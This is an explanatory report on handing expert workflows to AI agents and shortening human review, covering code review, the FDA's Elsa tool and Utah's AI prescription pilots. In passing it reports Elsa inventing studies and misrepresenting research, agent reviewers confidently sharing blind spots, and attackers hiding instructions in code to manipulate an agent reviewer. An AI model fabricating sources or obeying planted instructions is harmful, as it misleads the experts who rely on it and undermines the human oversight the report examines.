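# Automating expert work with AI agents, and what is lost when expert review is cut

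## What expert review does, and what an agent pipeline changes

In expert review, a qualified person examines finished work before it takes effect. For example, a second engineer reads a colleague's code before it reaches customers, or a law firm partner reads a junior's brief before it goes to court. Review usually comes near the end of an expert workflow, which is the full series of steps a professional follows to take a job from request to sign-off. At sign-off, a named person takes responsibility for the work.

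Companies, regulators and professions at first used AI for single steps in such chains. Some now give the whole chain to agents, AI systems that plan several steps and carry them out with tools, without a person directing each one. Review then becomes the slow part because people read no faster than before, and managers come under pressure to shorten it or hand it to software too. What they lose depends on what the reviewers contributed, which always included more than finding mistakes.

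### One code change, from request to sign-off

The best records of how review works come from software. Suppose a customer reports that an invoice shows the wrong date. An engineer finds the fault, edits the code, runs the tests and proposes the change to colleagues in what most of the industry calls a pull request. Google requires review for almost every code change, however small, and has published an account of how its teams do this. The author uploads the change with a description and runs automatic checks on it. One or more reviewers read the old and new code side by side and leave comments, and the author revises the change until the reviewers are satisfied.

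The change then needs three kinds of approval. Another engineer confirms that the code does what the author claims and that someone unfamiliar with it could understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there. Someone with a company qualification in the programming language confirms that the code follows its conventions. One reviewer often gives all three approvals, and an author who owns that part of the codebase and has the language qualification needs only the first from someone else. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Modern Code Review*, studied the logs of about nine million reviewed changes at Google and found that the process was quick. The median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took under four hours from start to finish.

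The engineer might use AI for one step, by asking an assistant to draft the fix or having a tool comment on the change before a colleague opens it. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) surveys about a decade of such tools, which predict review comments, rank files by priority or turn a comment into corrected code. Monperrus observes that they all speed up an activity inside a workflow that people still govern. The invoice fix still has an author who understood it and a colleague who approved it.

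An agent pipeline removes those two people or moves them. It consists of one or more agents that carry out an expert workflow, often with some agents checking others. The customer's complaint goes to an agent, which searches the code, makes an edit, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. A second agent reviews the result and a third judges whether the job is done. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes this arrangement as a closed loop. Many designs closely copy human organisation. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) cites MetaGPT, a framework that divides agents into roles like those of a software team, and SWE-agent, which builds and tests its code in a cycle. The same paper points to recent findings that agents working in parallel still often fail by overwriting or contradicting one another's changes, a problem human teams solved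 long ago with procedure.

Monperrus wants such pipelines to replace mandatory human review for most changes. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable. He proposes "agent sign-off" for everything else. This is an approval but not a sign-off as defined above, because no named person has answered for the work.

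When a person writes the invoice fix, the reviewer checks the reasoning of someone who already understands it. Osmani points out that an agent's reasoning usually disappears once the code exists, so a human reviewer has to reconstruct the purpose of the change and may be the first person to understand it. If the pipeline has no human reviewer, there may be nobody who understands the change.

A medical scan follows a similar chain, from a doctor's request, to the images, to a report that a radiologist signs. But in many hospitals a single radiologist does the work of reading a routine scan, and nobody reviews that reading. If software drafts the report, the radiologist becomes its reviewer rather than its author. If the draft instead goes straight to the treating doctor, no expert looks at the images. Doctors also frequently cannot undo a treatment, whereas engineers can undo a bad code change,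 often within minutes.

### What review is for

Formal code review goes back at least to IBM in the 1970s. Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* set out a procedure for a team of four: the program's designer, its coder, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. After a briefing and individual preparation, one member paraphrased the work aloud, covering every piece of logic at least once, while the team looked for errors. They were not to discuss solutions, because Fagan thought a team worked best with one objective at a time. The work's author then corrected the errors, and the moderator checked the corrections. If the corrections touched more than five percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

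Fagan estimated that the whole process took 90 to 100 people-hours for systems programming, and he advised sessions of no more than two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. He justified the effort on the grounds that correcting an error early took a tenth to a hundredth of the work of correcting it in the last half of development. Google's single reviewer and four-hour turnaround show that engineers had cut review down a great deal from Fagan's procedure before any agent wrote code.

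People still give finding errors as their first reason for review. For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 873 programmers and testers and 165 managers at Microsoft in 2012, and 44 percent of each group ranked it first. They also sorted 570 review comments by subject. Only 14 percent concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29 percent suggested improvements such as more readable code. These percentages count comments, so they don't measure the catch rate (the share of existing errors that a review finds). A reviewer who leaves six remarks on style and one on a serious fault may have found every error in the change. Still, the programmers said that finding defects demanded the deepest understanding of a change, and that this understanding was what they most often lacked.

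Review also spreads knowledge. The early Google employee who introduced it told Sadowski and colleagues that the main aims were to force developers to write code others could understand and to have more than one person familiar with each piece. *Code Review at Google* (Söderberg, 2020) lists knowledge sharing as the original goal and describes enforcing style, ensuring proper tests and overseeing security as benefits the company discovered later. It is harder to establish how much knowledge review spreads, though Google's developers had at least seen clearly more files than they had edited.

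Review teaches junior programmers. Managers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that they valued it for educating newer developers, and at Google people in their first year typically received more than twice as many comments per change as colleagues who had been there longer. Fagan also meant review to teach programmers, who learned within days which errors they tended to make. He insisted that managers should never use the results to appraise them.

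Review also has a deterrent effect, which begins before the reviewer opens the change. According to Google's account, many engineers would "cut corners" without review, leaving tests for later, and the moment before sending a change off prompts authors to tidy it up. Some Microsoft managers wanted to ensure that nobody could alter the code "secretly". Counting the faults that reviewers report misses this effect, because the deterred faults are avoided or fixed before review.

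Finally, review makes someone responsible. An approval attaches a name to a decision and leaves a record that others can consult years later. Monperrus argues that agents can serve every stated goal of review, but he lists only four: defects, style, knowledge transfer and team awareness. He treats accountability separately, as an objection to answer, and does not discuss deterrence.

### The ways of shortening it

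Compressed review is expert review that an organisation has shortened, limited to a sample or to some cases, or replaced with automated checks. Organisations do this mostly for speed. According to Osmani, code review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, but agents now write code faster than the senior can read it. Organisations also want to reduce the time experts spend on review, though estimates of that time vary. Monperrus says that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their hours on review and cites the Google study, but that study measured an average of 3.2 hours a week, or about 8 percent of a forty-hour week.

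People use the phrase "cutting review" for several quite different things:

- Reviewers spend less time on each item. Osmani gives a few minutes to changes that an agent's first pass has rated low-risk.
- Reviewers read a sample and release the rest unread.
- Reviewers read only the cases that look risky. This requires routing, which means deciding, case by case, whether work goes to an expert or is released without one. Under Osmani's scheme a change to a configuration file gets an automatic check and a glance, while a change to a payments system also gets two AI reviewers, a security check and a human who owns that system.
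- An AI reviewer, meaning an AI system that examines work and reports faults or approves it, takes the person's place. Osmani's example is Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, ships around 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading code. He writes detailed plans beforehand and relies on an automated gate afterwards.
- Nobody reviews the work at all.

Organisations can end up skipping review without choosing to. Osmani cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software analytics, showing that pull requests merged without review rose by 31 percent as teams moved from low to high use of AI. He thinks reviewers fell behind. He acknowledges that Faros has a commercial interest in that story.

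### Counting the errors that escape

The effect of all this on quality comes down to a short sum. An escaped error is one that passes every check and takes effect, and

escaped errors = items × error rate × (1 − catch rate).

The error rate here is the share of items that contain an error when they arrive for review, assuming for simplicity that no item contains more than one. The catch rate is what Fagan called "error detection efficiency," and he used it in much the same way: if inspections find half of all errors and a team has found ten in a module, about ten remain. The catch rate is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the errors. Fagan's figure of 82 percent for one insurance program is based on the errors that turned up in later testing and six months of use, so it leaves out any that stayed hidden.

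Suppose a department handles 1,000 items and gets 5 percent wrong. Reviewers catch 70 percent of the 50 errors and miss 15. The department then brings in agents and handles 3,000 items with the same reviewers, who now have a third of the time for each. If the error rate stays at 5 percent and the catch rate falls to 40 percent, reviewers miss 90 of the 150 errors. If the agents make fewer errors than the people they replaced and get only 2 percent wrong, reviewers with the same 40 percent catch rate miss 36 of the 60 errors.

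| | Items | Error rate | Catch rate | Escaped errors | Escaped per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 1,000 | 5% | 70% | 15 | 15 |
| Agents, equally error-prone | 3,000 | 5% | 40% | 90 | 30 |
| Agents, more accurate | 3,000 | 2% | 40% | 36 | 12 |

These numbers are illustrative, and the rest of the dispute over expert review is largely about their real values. The bottom row shows how two people could disagree about the same department, because each item is safer than it was before the agents came, but more than twice as many errors reach the public. To bring the total back to 15 at that volume, the department would need either a catch rate of 75 percent or an error rate of about 0.8 percent.

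Two ways of cutting review can take the same time but miss different numbers of errors. Suppose reviewers facing 3,000 items, 150 of them wrong, read only 600 but read them carefully, catching 70 percent of the errors they contain. If they choose the 600 at random, they will meet about 30 errors and catch 21, and 129 will escape. If good routing puts 120 of the 150 errors among the 600, they will catch 84, and 66 will escape. The advantage depends entirely on how well someone can identify the risky items in advance. Random sampling, unlike routing, also gives a fair estimate of how many errors are in the unread items.

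The sum leaves out responsibility, and its terms affect one another. If easy mistakes are the first that agents stop making, the remaining errors will be harder to spot, and the catch rate may fall even for a reviewer with plenty of time. Weaker deterrence would raise the error rate. Engineers who no longer read one another's code may get worse at reviewing it, which would lower the catch rate some years later, when few people would connect the two.

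The rate of escaped errors also doesn't reflect severity, since every error counts as one. Going from fifteen escaped errors per thousand to twelve is an improvement if the errors are wrong dates on invoices. In a hospital, twelve could be worse than fifteen if more of them were missed tumours.

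## Which expert workflows and reviews are being handed to agents

In late 2026, a person still signs most of the expert work that AI helps produce, but what that person looks at before signing varies widely. The table covers eight workflows, and its last column separates routine use from pilots and plans.

| Workflow | What the expert reviewer did | What software now does | Who still signs | Status in late 2026 |
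|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A colleague read each change before release | Writes and tests changes, gives a first review, sometimes approves | Usually a colleague, on some teams nobody | Routine use |
| Drug regulation | Government scientists checked a company's evidence | Searches, summarises, drafts, analyses data | Agency staff | Routine use as an aid; wider use of agents in reviews announced |
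| Prescription renewal | A physician decided whether the patient should stay on the drug | Questions the patient, checks records, recommends renewal | A physician, until the pilot's second phase | Pilot in Utah |
| Breast-cancer screening | In many European programmes, two radiologists read each scan | Scores scans, sometimes in place of the second reading | A radiologist | Trials and some regular programmes |
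| Evidence reviews in medicine | Two researchers separately chose studies and extracted data | Sorts abstracts, extracts data | The review's authors | Use for single steps; trials of more |
| Scientific peer review | Specialists judged a manuscript | Checks manuscripts, drafts comments | The editor | Trials |
| Legal documents and contracts | Lawyers read for relevance, risk or confidential material | Sorts documents, flags clauses, blacks out passages | A lawyer or records officer | Routine use for some tasks |
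| Audit and accounting | Auditors tested a sample of transactions | Scans whole ledgers for odd entries | The audit partner | Routine use as an aid |

These arrangements differ more than the signature column suggests, because a qualified person does not always examine each item before it takes effect. In most rows somebody does, and the software shortens the job by collecting, sorting or drafting. A screening programme that replaces the second radiologist with AI still keeps the first. In two rows, a case can go through without any expert involved. Some software teams merge changes that nobody has read, and Utah has agreed to let an AI system renew prescriptions before a physician sees them, though the pilot had not reached that stage after seven months.

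Outside software, two American government bodies have left unusually full public records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave an AI tool to its whole staff but did not formally change who makes decisions. Utah's regulators suspended rules that require a physician to make the decision.

### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its scientists judge whether a drug is safe and effective from company documents that can run to millions of pages. In June 2025 the agency launched Elsa, an AI tool that helps staff read, summarise and write documents. Jeremy Walsh, then its chief AI officer, said that about 1 percent of staff had regularly used generative AI in early 2025 and that more than 80 percent now did, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*. The 80 percent figure is a weak guide to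 how much expert work AI now does, because it presumably includes staff who only use AI to tidy emails as well as those who use it to summarise clinical trials.

The Decoder also reports that AI cut administrative tasks from ten days to 20 minutes in early pilot projects. Even if that is accurate, the effect on total review time depends on how much of a reviewer's week goes to administration. According to the law firm Skadden, FDA officials estimated at a 2026 legal conference that staff had spent about half their time gathering information from guidance, regulatory history and companies' submissions. If Elsa did all of that gathering instantly and nothing else changed, reviewers could handle twice as many applications. Any further speed-up would have to come from spending less time judging the evidence.

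Elsa began as an assistant for single tasks. Version 4.0, which the FDA (2026) announced on 6 May, moves it closer to an agent. Staff can now set up custom agents, generate documents and run data analyses. The agency also combined more than 40 sources of application data in one platform, HALO, and began connecting Elsa to it. Walsh said that staff used to bring data to Elsa, but now "Elsa sits on top of our data." This makes the output harder to check. A scientist who uploads five documents and asks for a summary knows what went into it. If Elsa searches the agency's records instead, the scientist has to trust that it found the right ones, or repeat the search.

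The FDA's plans for agents go further than the use it describes. In December 2025 it announced that it would expand the use of agents to support premarket reviews and inspections (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). Nearly a year later, the agency still described its staff as using the technology in an "assistive capacity" for that work, according to Keller and Heckman's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026). The title uses "super intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence," not because the system is more capable.

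Several employees told CNN in the summer of 2025 that Elsa regularly invented studies and misrepresented research. Walsh acknowledged that it could produce false statements, as other language models do. A scientist can expose an invented study fairly quickly by looking it up, but Steven Musser, a senior official in the FDA's food programme, described a weakness that takes much longer to check. In his example, cited by Skadden, an AI tool reports that 100 papers conclude a substance is dangerous and three conclude that it isn't, without assessing the quality of each study's design. The three might be the only sound ones. To find out, staff have to read the papers, which is the work they use the tool to avoid. Musser added that the output can change from one query to the next.

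In its announcement of Elsa 4.0, the FDA states that "human subject matter experts verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation." If staff do this, Elsa shortens the experts' work without removing any experts. But the announcement includes no figures on how many of Elsa's mistakes staff catch, and such thorough checking would use up a good part of the time saved.

The agency is also short of people to do it. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that large numbers of staff left through layoffs and early retirements in 2025, and that more than 1,000 jobs were open in November 2026. Marty Makary, the commissioner who championed Elsa, had said annual savings of at least $120 million would help pay for rehiring up to 3,000 scientists. He has since resigned, and Walsh has also left. Michael Davis, who runs the centre that reviews drugs, said in June that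 morale and retention were his "number one priority," according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming*.

None of this shows that FDA staff accept Elsa's output without checking it. A staff shortage could make the tool more valuable if Elsa frees the remaining scientists from collecting documents. But the shortage also gives managers a reason to count a quick look as verification, and outsiders can't currently tell which is happening.

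### Legal documents, audits and inspections

Lawyers and records staff at the FDA appear to have handed more of their reading to AI than its scientists have. Anyone may request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency removes confidential commercial information before releasing them. Tiffany Branch, the director of the FDA's management office, described AI that makes these redactions automatically, and officials put its accuracy at 98 percent. Elsa also helps with decisions earlier in a request that disclosure experts used to make by hand, such as whether a company has acknowledged that its application exists.

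Whether 98 percent accuracy is good or alarming depends on the kind of mistakes the software makes. If it hides 98 of every 100 confidential passages, a release containing 1,000 of them would expose 20, and nobody can take back a trade secret after a competitor has read it. If the mistakes are mostly harmless passages hidden needlessly, the person who asked for the records loses some information but can challenge the decision. It also matters how often the experts who did the work before made mistakes, and whether one of them still reads the redacted pages before release.

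The agency has piloted a second legal use, technology-assisted review of documents for lawsuits. Lawyers usually label some of the documents, and software uses those labels to sort the rest. Private litigants have relied on this method for more than a decade. It is an early form of routing, because lawyers read only the documents the software selects, and they still answer to the court for what they hand over. Contract review works in much the same way when software compares each clause with a company's standard terms and passes the unusual ones to a lawyer. In both cases lawyers still judge the documents that reach them, but they may never see one that the software wrongly sets aside.

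Since long before AI, financial auditors have tested only a sample of a large company's transactions, and a partner has signed an opinion on the accounts as a whole. Software that scans the entire ledger for odd entries covers transactions that the auditors would never have opened. But if auditors concentrate on the flagged entries and lose the habit of looking elsewhere, they would be more likely to miss a fraud made up of ordinary-looking entries.

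The FDA is trying a comparable approach with its site inspections. In May 2026 it announced a pilot that uses AI to pick low-risk facilities for a one-day screening inspection. An inspector still visits, but the visit is shorter because the facility is rated low-risk. Musser said an inspection driven entirely by AI remains theoretical.

The FDA's use of AI is less clear when the agency accuses a company of something. FDA officials have said publicly that they don't use AI for enforcement or external communications. But at the conference, officials acknowledged using it in work on warning letters about promotional material. Skadden advises companies that receive such a letter to look for signs that AI-generated analysis contributed to its conclusions without human review. A law firm has reason to give that advice even if this has never happened. Still, the two official statements are hard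 to reconcile, and a warning letter takes effect when it arrives.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

State and federal laws technically do not let an AI program handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived those requirements for a pilot, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A 2024 state law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend particular rules for a company for a limited time so that the state can test the company's product. The office's partner in the pilot is Doctronic, a telehealth company. The state called the pilot the first approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions on prescription renewals, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication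 Renewals* (2026).

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes Doctronic's proposed workflow for renewing prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the label and queries Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, to check whether a doctor has since changed the dose. It then asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it still works, and also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illness and lab tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to a pharmacy. A physician takes over if they don't, or if the patient or pharmacist asks for one. The system may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

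This is an agent pipeline, which Doctronic describes as a multi-agent system. The agreement reduces the physicians' role in three phases. In October 2026, Utah let a second company, Nolla Health, use a similar schedule for acne treatments.

| | A physician approves each case first | A physician reviews each case afterwards | A physician samples cases monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% from then on |
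| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% from then on |

Only the first column counts as expert review, because in the other two the prescription has already gone out. Utah therefore removes the expert when it moves to the second column, even though physicians would still look at every case. Late review is less dangerous for a renewal than for most medical decisions, because the patient was already taking the drug and a physician who spots a problem within days can call the patient. By the third phase, physicians would see at most 10 percent of renewals. Doctronic would also have a language model check all patient interactions, and pharmacists would see a label saying that the renewal came from an AI system.

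The numbers in the first column are small for judging whether renewals are safe. If physicians found no dangerous renewal among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence limit. After 1,250 patients without one, the limit would fall to about 0.24 percent. The agreement lists about 190 drugs, so 250 patients with one renewal each would average little more than one renewal per drug, with more for common drugs and none for some others. The list includes vitamins and hay-fever tablets, but also flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and blood thinners such as apixaban. Physicians could learn little about the safety of flecainide renewals from a good record on hay-fever tablets.

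Published accounts of these thresholds disagree. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, drawing on Politico, describes physicians reviewing the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement's drug list uses nine classes, so this would be a much stronger test, covering 2,250 prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the company sampling 10 percent of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires physicians to review all of them. The agreement seems more reliable, although the office's director can approve amendments to the proposal in writing. For each phase, the proposal lists measures that Doctronic will track, such as how often physicians agree with the system, but it sets no score that the system must reach before the next phase begins.

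### What the pilot has found so far

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, with physicians approving every renewal. By then the state had published results for the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the system recommended renewal for 720 and passed the other 280 to a physician. The first physician to review the 720 recommendations agreed with about 655 (91 percent) and wanted more information, such as a lab result, for the other 65. A second physician reviewed those 65 and found about two-thirds acceptable as they stood, which left roughly 22 where neither physician was satisfied.

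Doctronic and the state have some reason to be encouraged by this. Physicians often disagree about renewals, and the second physician's verdicts suggest that some of the first's objections came from ordinary differences in caution. But the state reached its 97 percent figure by counting a case as acceptable if either physician approved it, so every split decision counted as a success for the system. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. The state has begun an independent review.

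The physicians also judged each renewal from information the system had gathered, and independent physicians would have faced the same limit. If the system failed to ask about a new symptom, or a patient misunderstood the question, the physician would have seen a record that looked complete and agreed. Agreement therefore doesn't show that a recommendation was correct, and only follow-up of patients could show how often the approved recommendations were wrong. Doctronic's earlier evidence is similarly limited. The company told regulators that its system's treatment plans matched physicians' in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases, but urgent care deals with new complaints, not with whether to continue a long-term drug.

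Physicians thought 31 percent of the 280 cases that the system referred to them, or about 87, did not need a physician. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Doctronic has a financial incentive to do so, since it charges only $4 a renewal and each case that goes to a physician costs it money. In its data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state's policy office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" for a new system. Tuning would save physicians' time on the 87 unnecessary cases, but the system could also approve some of the 193 that physicians agreed they should see.

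About three months into the pilot, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents. According to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the cases in which the system and the physicians disagreed carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought its guardrails made harm to typical users unlikely. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases. The safety record so far can't show how the system would perform alone, because a physician had to authorise each renewal.

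### The dispute over what a renewal is

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment can stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. On this view, a renewal is also a chance for the physician to check whether the patient should still be taking the drug.

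Doctronic fairly points out in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient, or work through a standard set of questions. If so, many patients would get more attention from the software than from their doctor's office. Its agreement also requires patients to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. Both sides could be right about different patients. The standard questions may be enough for someone whose blood pressure has been stable for years, but if a patient's depression has slowly worsened, a doctor who knows them might notice what they don't report. A comparison of patients' health under the two arrangements would be more informative than agreement rates, but nobody has published one yet.

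The state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials reasoned that the programme already met the standard of care because a licensed physician was reviewing every decision. That was a good answer in April, but it will no longer apply once the second phase starts and physicians stop reviewing every decision. The board's letter was mostly about what would happen after that point. Officials promised that the system would have to show consistent safety before the second phase. They have since set up a joint working group with the board and dropped two drugs from the list. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

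Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warned in *JAMA Health Forum* of a different problem, "scope creep," in which a vendor significantly changes an AI system after its adoption and faces less scrutiny for the changes than it did at the start. Utah's programme has since widened, though through new agreements rather than changes to an old one. In April, officials defended the Doctronic pilot partly by saying that its system could not start new prescriptions. Six months later, the state allowed Nolla's system to start them.

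Nolla's new pilot covers a narrower field and is in some ways more tightly supervised. Its software studies photographs of a patient's face, scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The company met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and the board chose a physician to oversee the reviews. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two other pilots that the state approved in October. August AI will renew existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for pelvic-floor conditions. Licensed clinicians will check the work at first, and both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce that oversight.

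Nolla's chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that the company's prescriptions will still carry a clinician's name, although no person writes them, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a physician will approve each prescription before it goes out. From the 101st patient on, a pharmacist will have no assurance that any physician has seen the case, despite the name on the prescription.

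## Three views on how much expert review to keep

People disagree about whether an acne prescription that carries a clinician's name, but that no physician may have read, is a sensible economy or a failure of oversight. Programmers have argued over this question more fully than anyone else, and *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes how far apart their views are. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Guidelines from Debian, which maintains a free operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require a person to review every pull request. A third view is that experts should review only the risky work.

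### Ending routine human review

Monperrus argues that agents can serve every goal of review more cheaply than people, that having AI write code and people review it is a dead end, and that human review is no longer worth requiring for most changes.

Monperrus argues that human reviewers notice surface problems but are unreliable at finding deep errors of logic. An agent can read the whole file, its tests, its documentation and the history of each function, then write and test a fix instead of leaving a comment. Agents are equally thorough at any hour, and can enforce style and check for known security weaknesses more systematically than a person can. They can also explain every change as it merges, which he considers a more dependable way to share knowledge than a busy colleague's remarks. He admits that informal conversation between colleagues would suffer, and suggests pair programming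 and mentoring to make up for it.

Monperrus gives two reasons for the dead end. Agents' code usually looks right even when it contains subtle errors, so reviewers approve it because it reads well and passes the tests. The review queue also grows as fast as the agents write code, which turns review into a formality. A company that insists on human review therefore loses the speed of AI without keeping the quality that review used to give. He would have an independent agent review the work and call in a person only when the agents are unsure or the change crosses a risk threshold.

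Monperrus's claim about cost is the least well supported. He presents no new experiment, and his main evidence is that agents resolve over 80 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults. Fixing a reported fault is a different task from finding an unnoticed one. His claim depends on how agents compare with people at detecting defects and on whether agents fail together, both of which he listed as subjects for future research in an earlier draft. He also concedes that nobody has fully solved the problem of attackers hiding instructions in code to manipulate the agent reviewing it.

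Some programmers already build software without reading its code. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, describes making this a rule. For a service that reports football scores, he would write down what users need, such as correct scores within 200 milliseconds and no leaked passwords. Agents turn those needs into tests, models other than the one that wrote the code review it, and he tries out the finished product himself. He admits that it isn't yet safe to stop reading code, and he accepts some extra failures in exchange for speed.

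In radiology, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and the cardiologist Eric Topol also think that having a person check AI's work often disappoints. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study by Rajpurkar's team in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI alone beat 78 percent of them on one standard measure of accuracy, but showing them its output did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave it too little weight. Rajpurkar and Topol would rather divide the work. In one of the three arrangements they propose, AI clears normal scans alone and sends abnormal ones to a radiologist. ChestLink, a system certified in Europe, is a precedent. According to *Beyond autonomy*, an article that opposes AI doctors, ChestLink reports 36.4 percent of normal chest X-rays without a radiologist and has a sensitivity of 99.9 percent, meaning it misses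 about one abnormal scan in a thousand.

Rajpurkar and Topol are more cautious than Monperrus. In RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, they ask for clinical pilots and a certification system, and Rajpurkar rejects complete automation based on current evidence. He has a commercial interest as a co-founder of a2z Radiology AI, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*.

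### Reviewing only what is risky

Osmani thinks the days when a person read every line of code are over, because review kept pace only while reading code was faster than writing it. But he opposes letting a closed loop of agents approve its own work, because the models may share blind spots and confidently agree on the same mistake. Anyone who relies on their verdict has what he calls "borrowed confidence."

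He would decide how much human review a change gets by asking how much damage an error could do, how long the code will stay in use and how many people need to understand it. A developer working alone on a product without users can rely mostly on tests. The danger comes when the product gains users and the developer keeps relying mostly on tests for a few months too long. In a large, old system, AI can take the first pass at everything while people read the parts where a mistake could hurt someone and spot-check the rest. People would also decide whether a change is worth making and look for unwritten requirements, which a model reviewing the existing code rarely flags.

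The team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has made this approach a target. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026) sets the goal that most pull requests should merge with at most one human involved, with no increase in reverts or incidents. The team tracks how many people approve each change and how long it waits for them, and it treats the revert rate (the share of merged changes later undone) as a limit. Wang and coauthors reason that repairing bad code also takes human time, so cutting review saves nothing if people spend the same hours on repairs.

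The one human may be the change's author, so this goal doesn't guarantee that anyone else checks it. The revert rate also counts only mistakes that somebody notices and can undo. This measure works tolerably for a broken button in an app, but less well in medicine or law, where harm can be slow to appear or hard to undo.

GitLab (2026), which sells software development tools, proposes instead that an agent's autonomy should depend on how well people can verify its output. Its guide describes four stages, from a person approving every step to no human involvement. A team may not skip a stage, and it should set a required success rate before moving to the next one. A named person stays accountable throughout. Utah's agreement with Doctronic would not meet these requirements because it sets no such success rate.

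Osmani's rule and GitLab's can lead to opposite decisions. Osmani would send a change to a payments system to an expert because an error could cost a great deal, even though engineers may be able to test the change thoroughly. GitLab's rule could instead justify more caution about renewing a stable patient's prescription, which is usually low-risk but hard to verify because harm may take months to appear. An organisation that wants to review only risky work therefore has to consider both how bad an error would be and how soon anyone would find it.

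Monperrus also keeps human reviewers for high-risk changes, so in practice his position may seem close to GitLab's. But he thinks agents have already proved they can handle routine changes on their own, while GitLab wants each team to show this with its own evidence before it removes any reviewers. Anthropic and GitLab both sell tools for this kind of work and gain when customers let agents do more of it, so neither has much incentive to publicise cases where a risky change was wrongly treated as routine.

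### Keeping expert review

Many people who want to keep expert review accept that AI can find errors. They argue that finding errors is only part of a reviewer's job, and that a check in name only gives false assurance.

In software, people often argue for keeping review on the grounds that developers are responsible for their code. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) examines what several well-known programmers have written about working with AI. Armin Ronacher says AI doesn't own the code, so he takes responsibility for every line and still reviews a lot. Simon Willison calls it a dereliction of duty to deliver code without proof that it works, and complains about junior engineers who leave their reviewers to find out whether it does. Mitchell Hashimoto asks people never to ship AI-written code "without a thorough manual review."

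Review also spreads responsibility across a team. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) warns that a tool can take over part of the judging but cannot bear responsibility for it. If AI writes the code, points out its faults and proposes the fixes, the human who approves it is formally accountable for a judgement they mostly didn't make. Newman and colleagues cite research by Alami and others, who found that AI review tools weaken a team's collective accountability, partly because the relationship isn't reciprocal. A colleague has two reasons to be careful that an AI reviewer lacks. They may have to maintain the code later, and they will want the author to review their code carefully in return.

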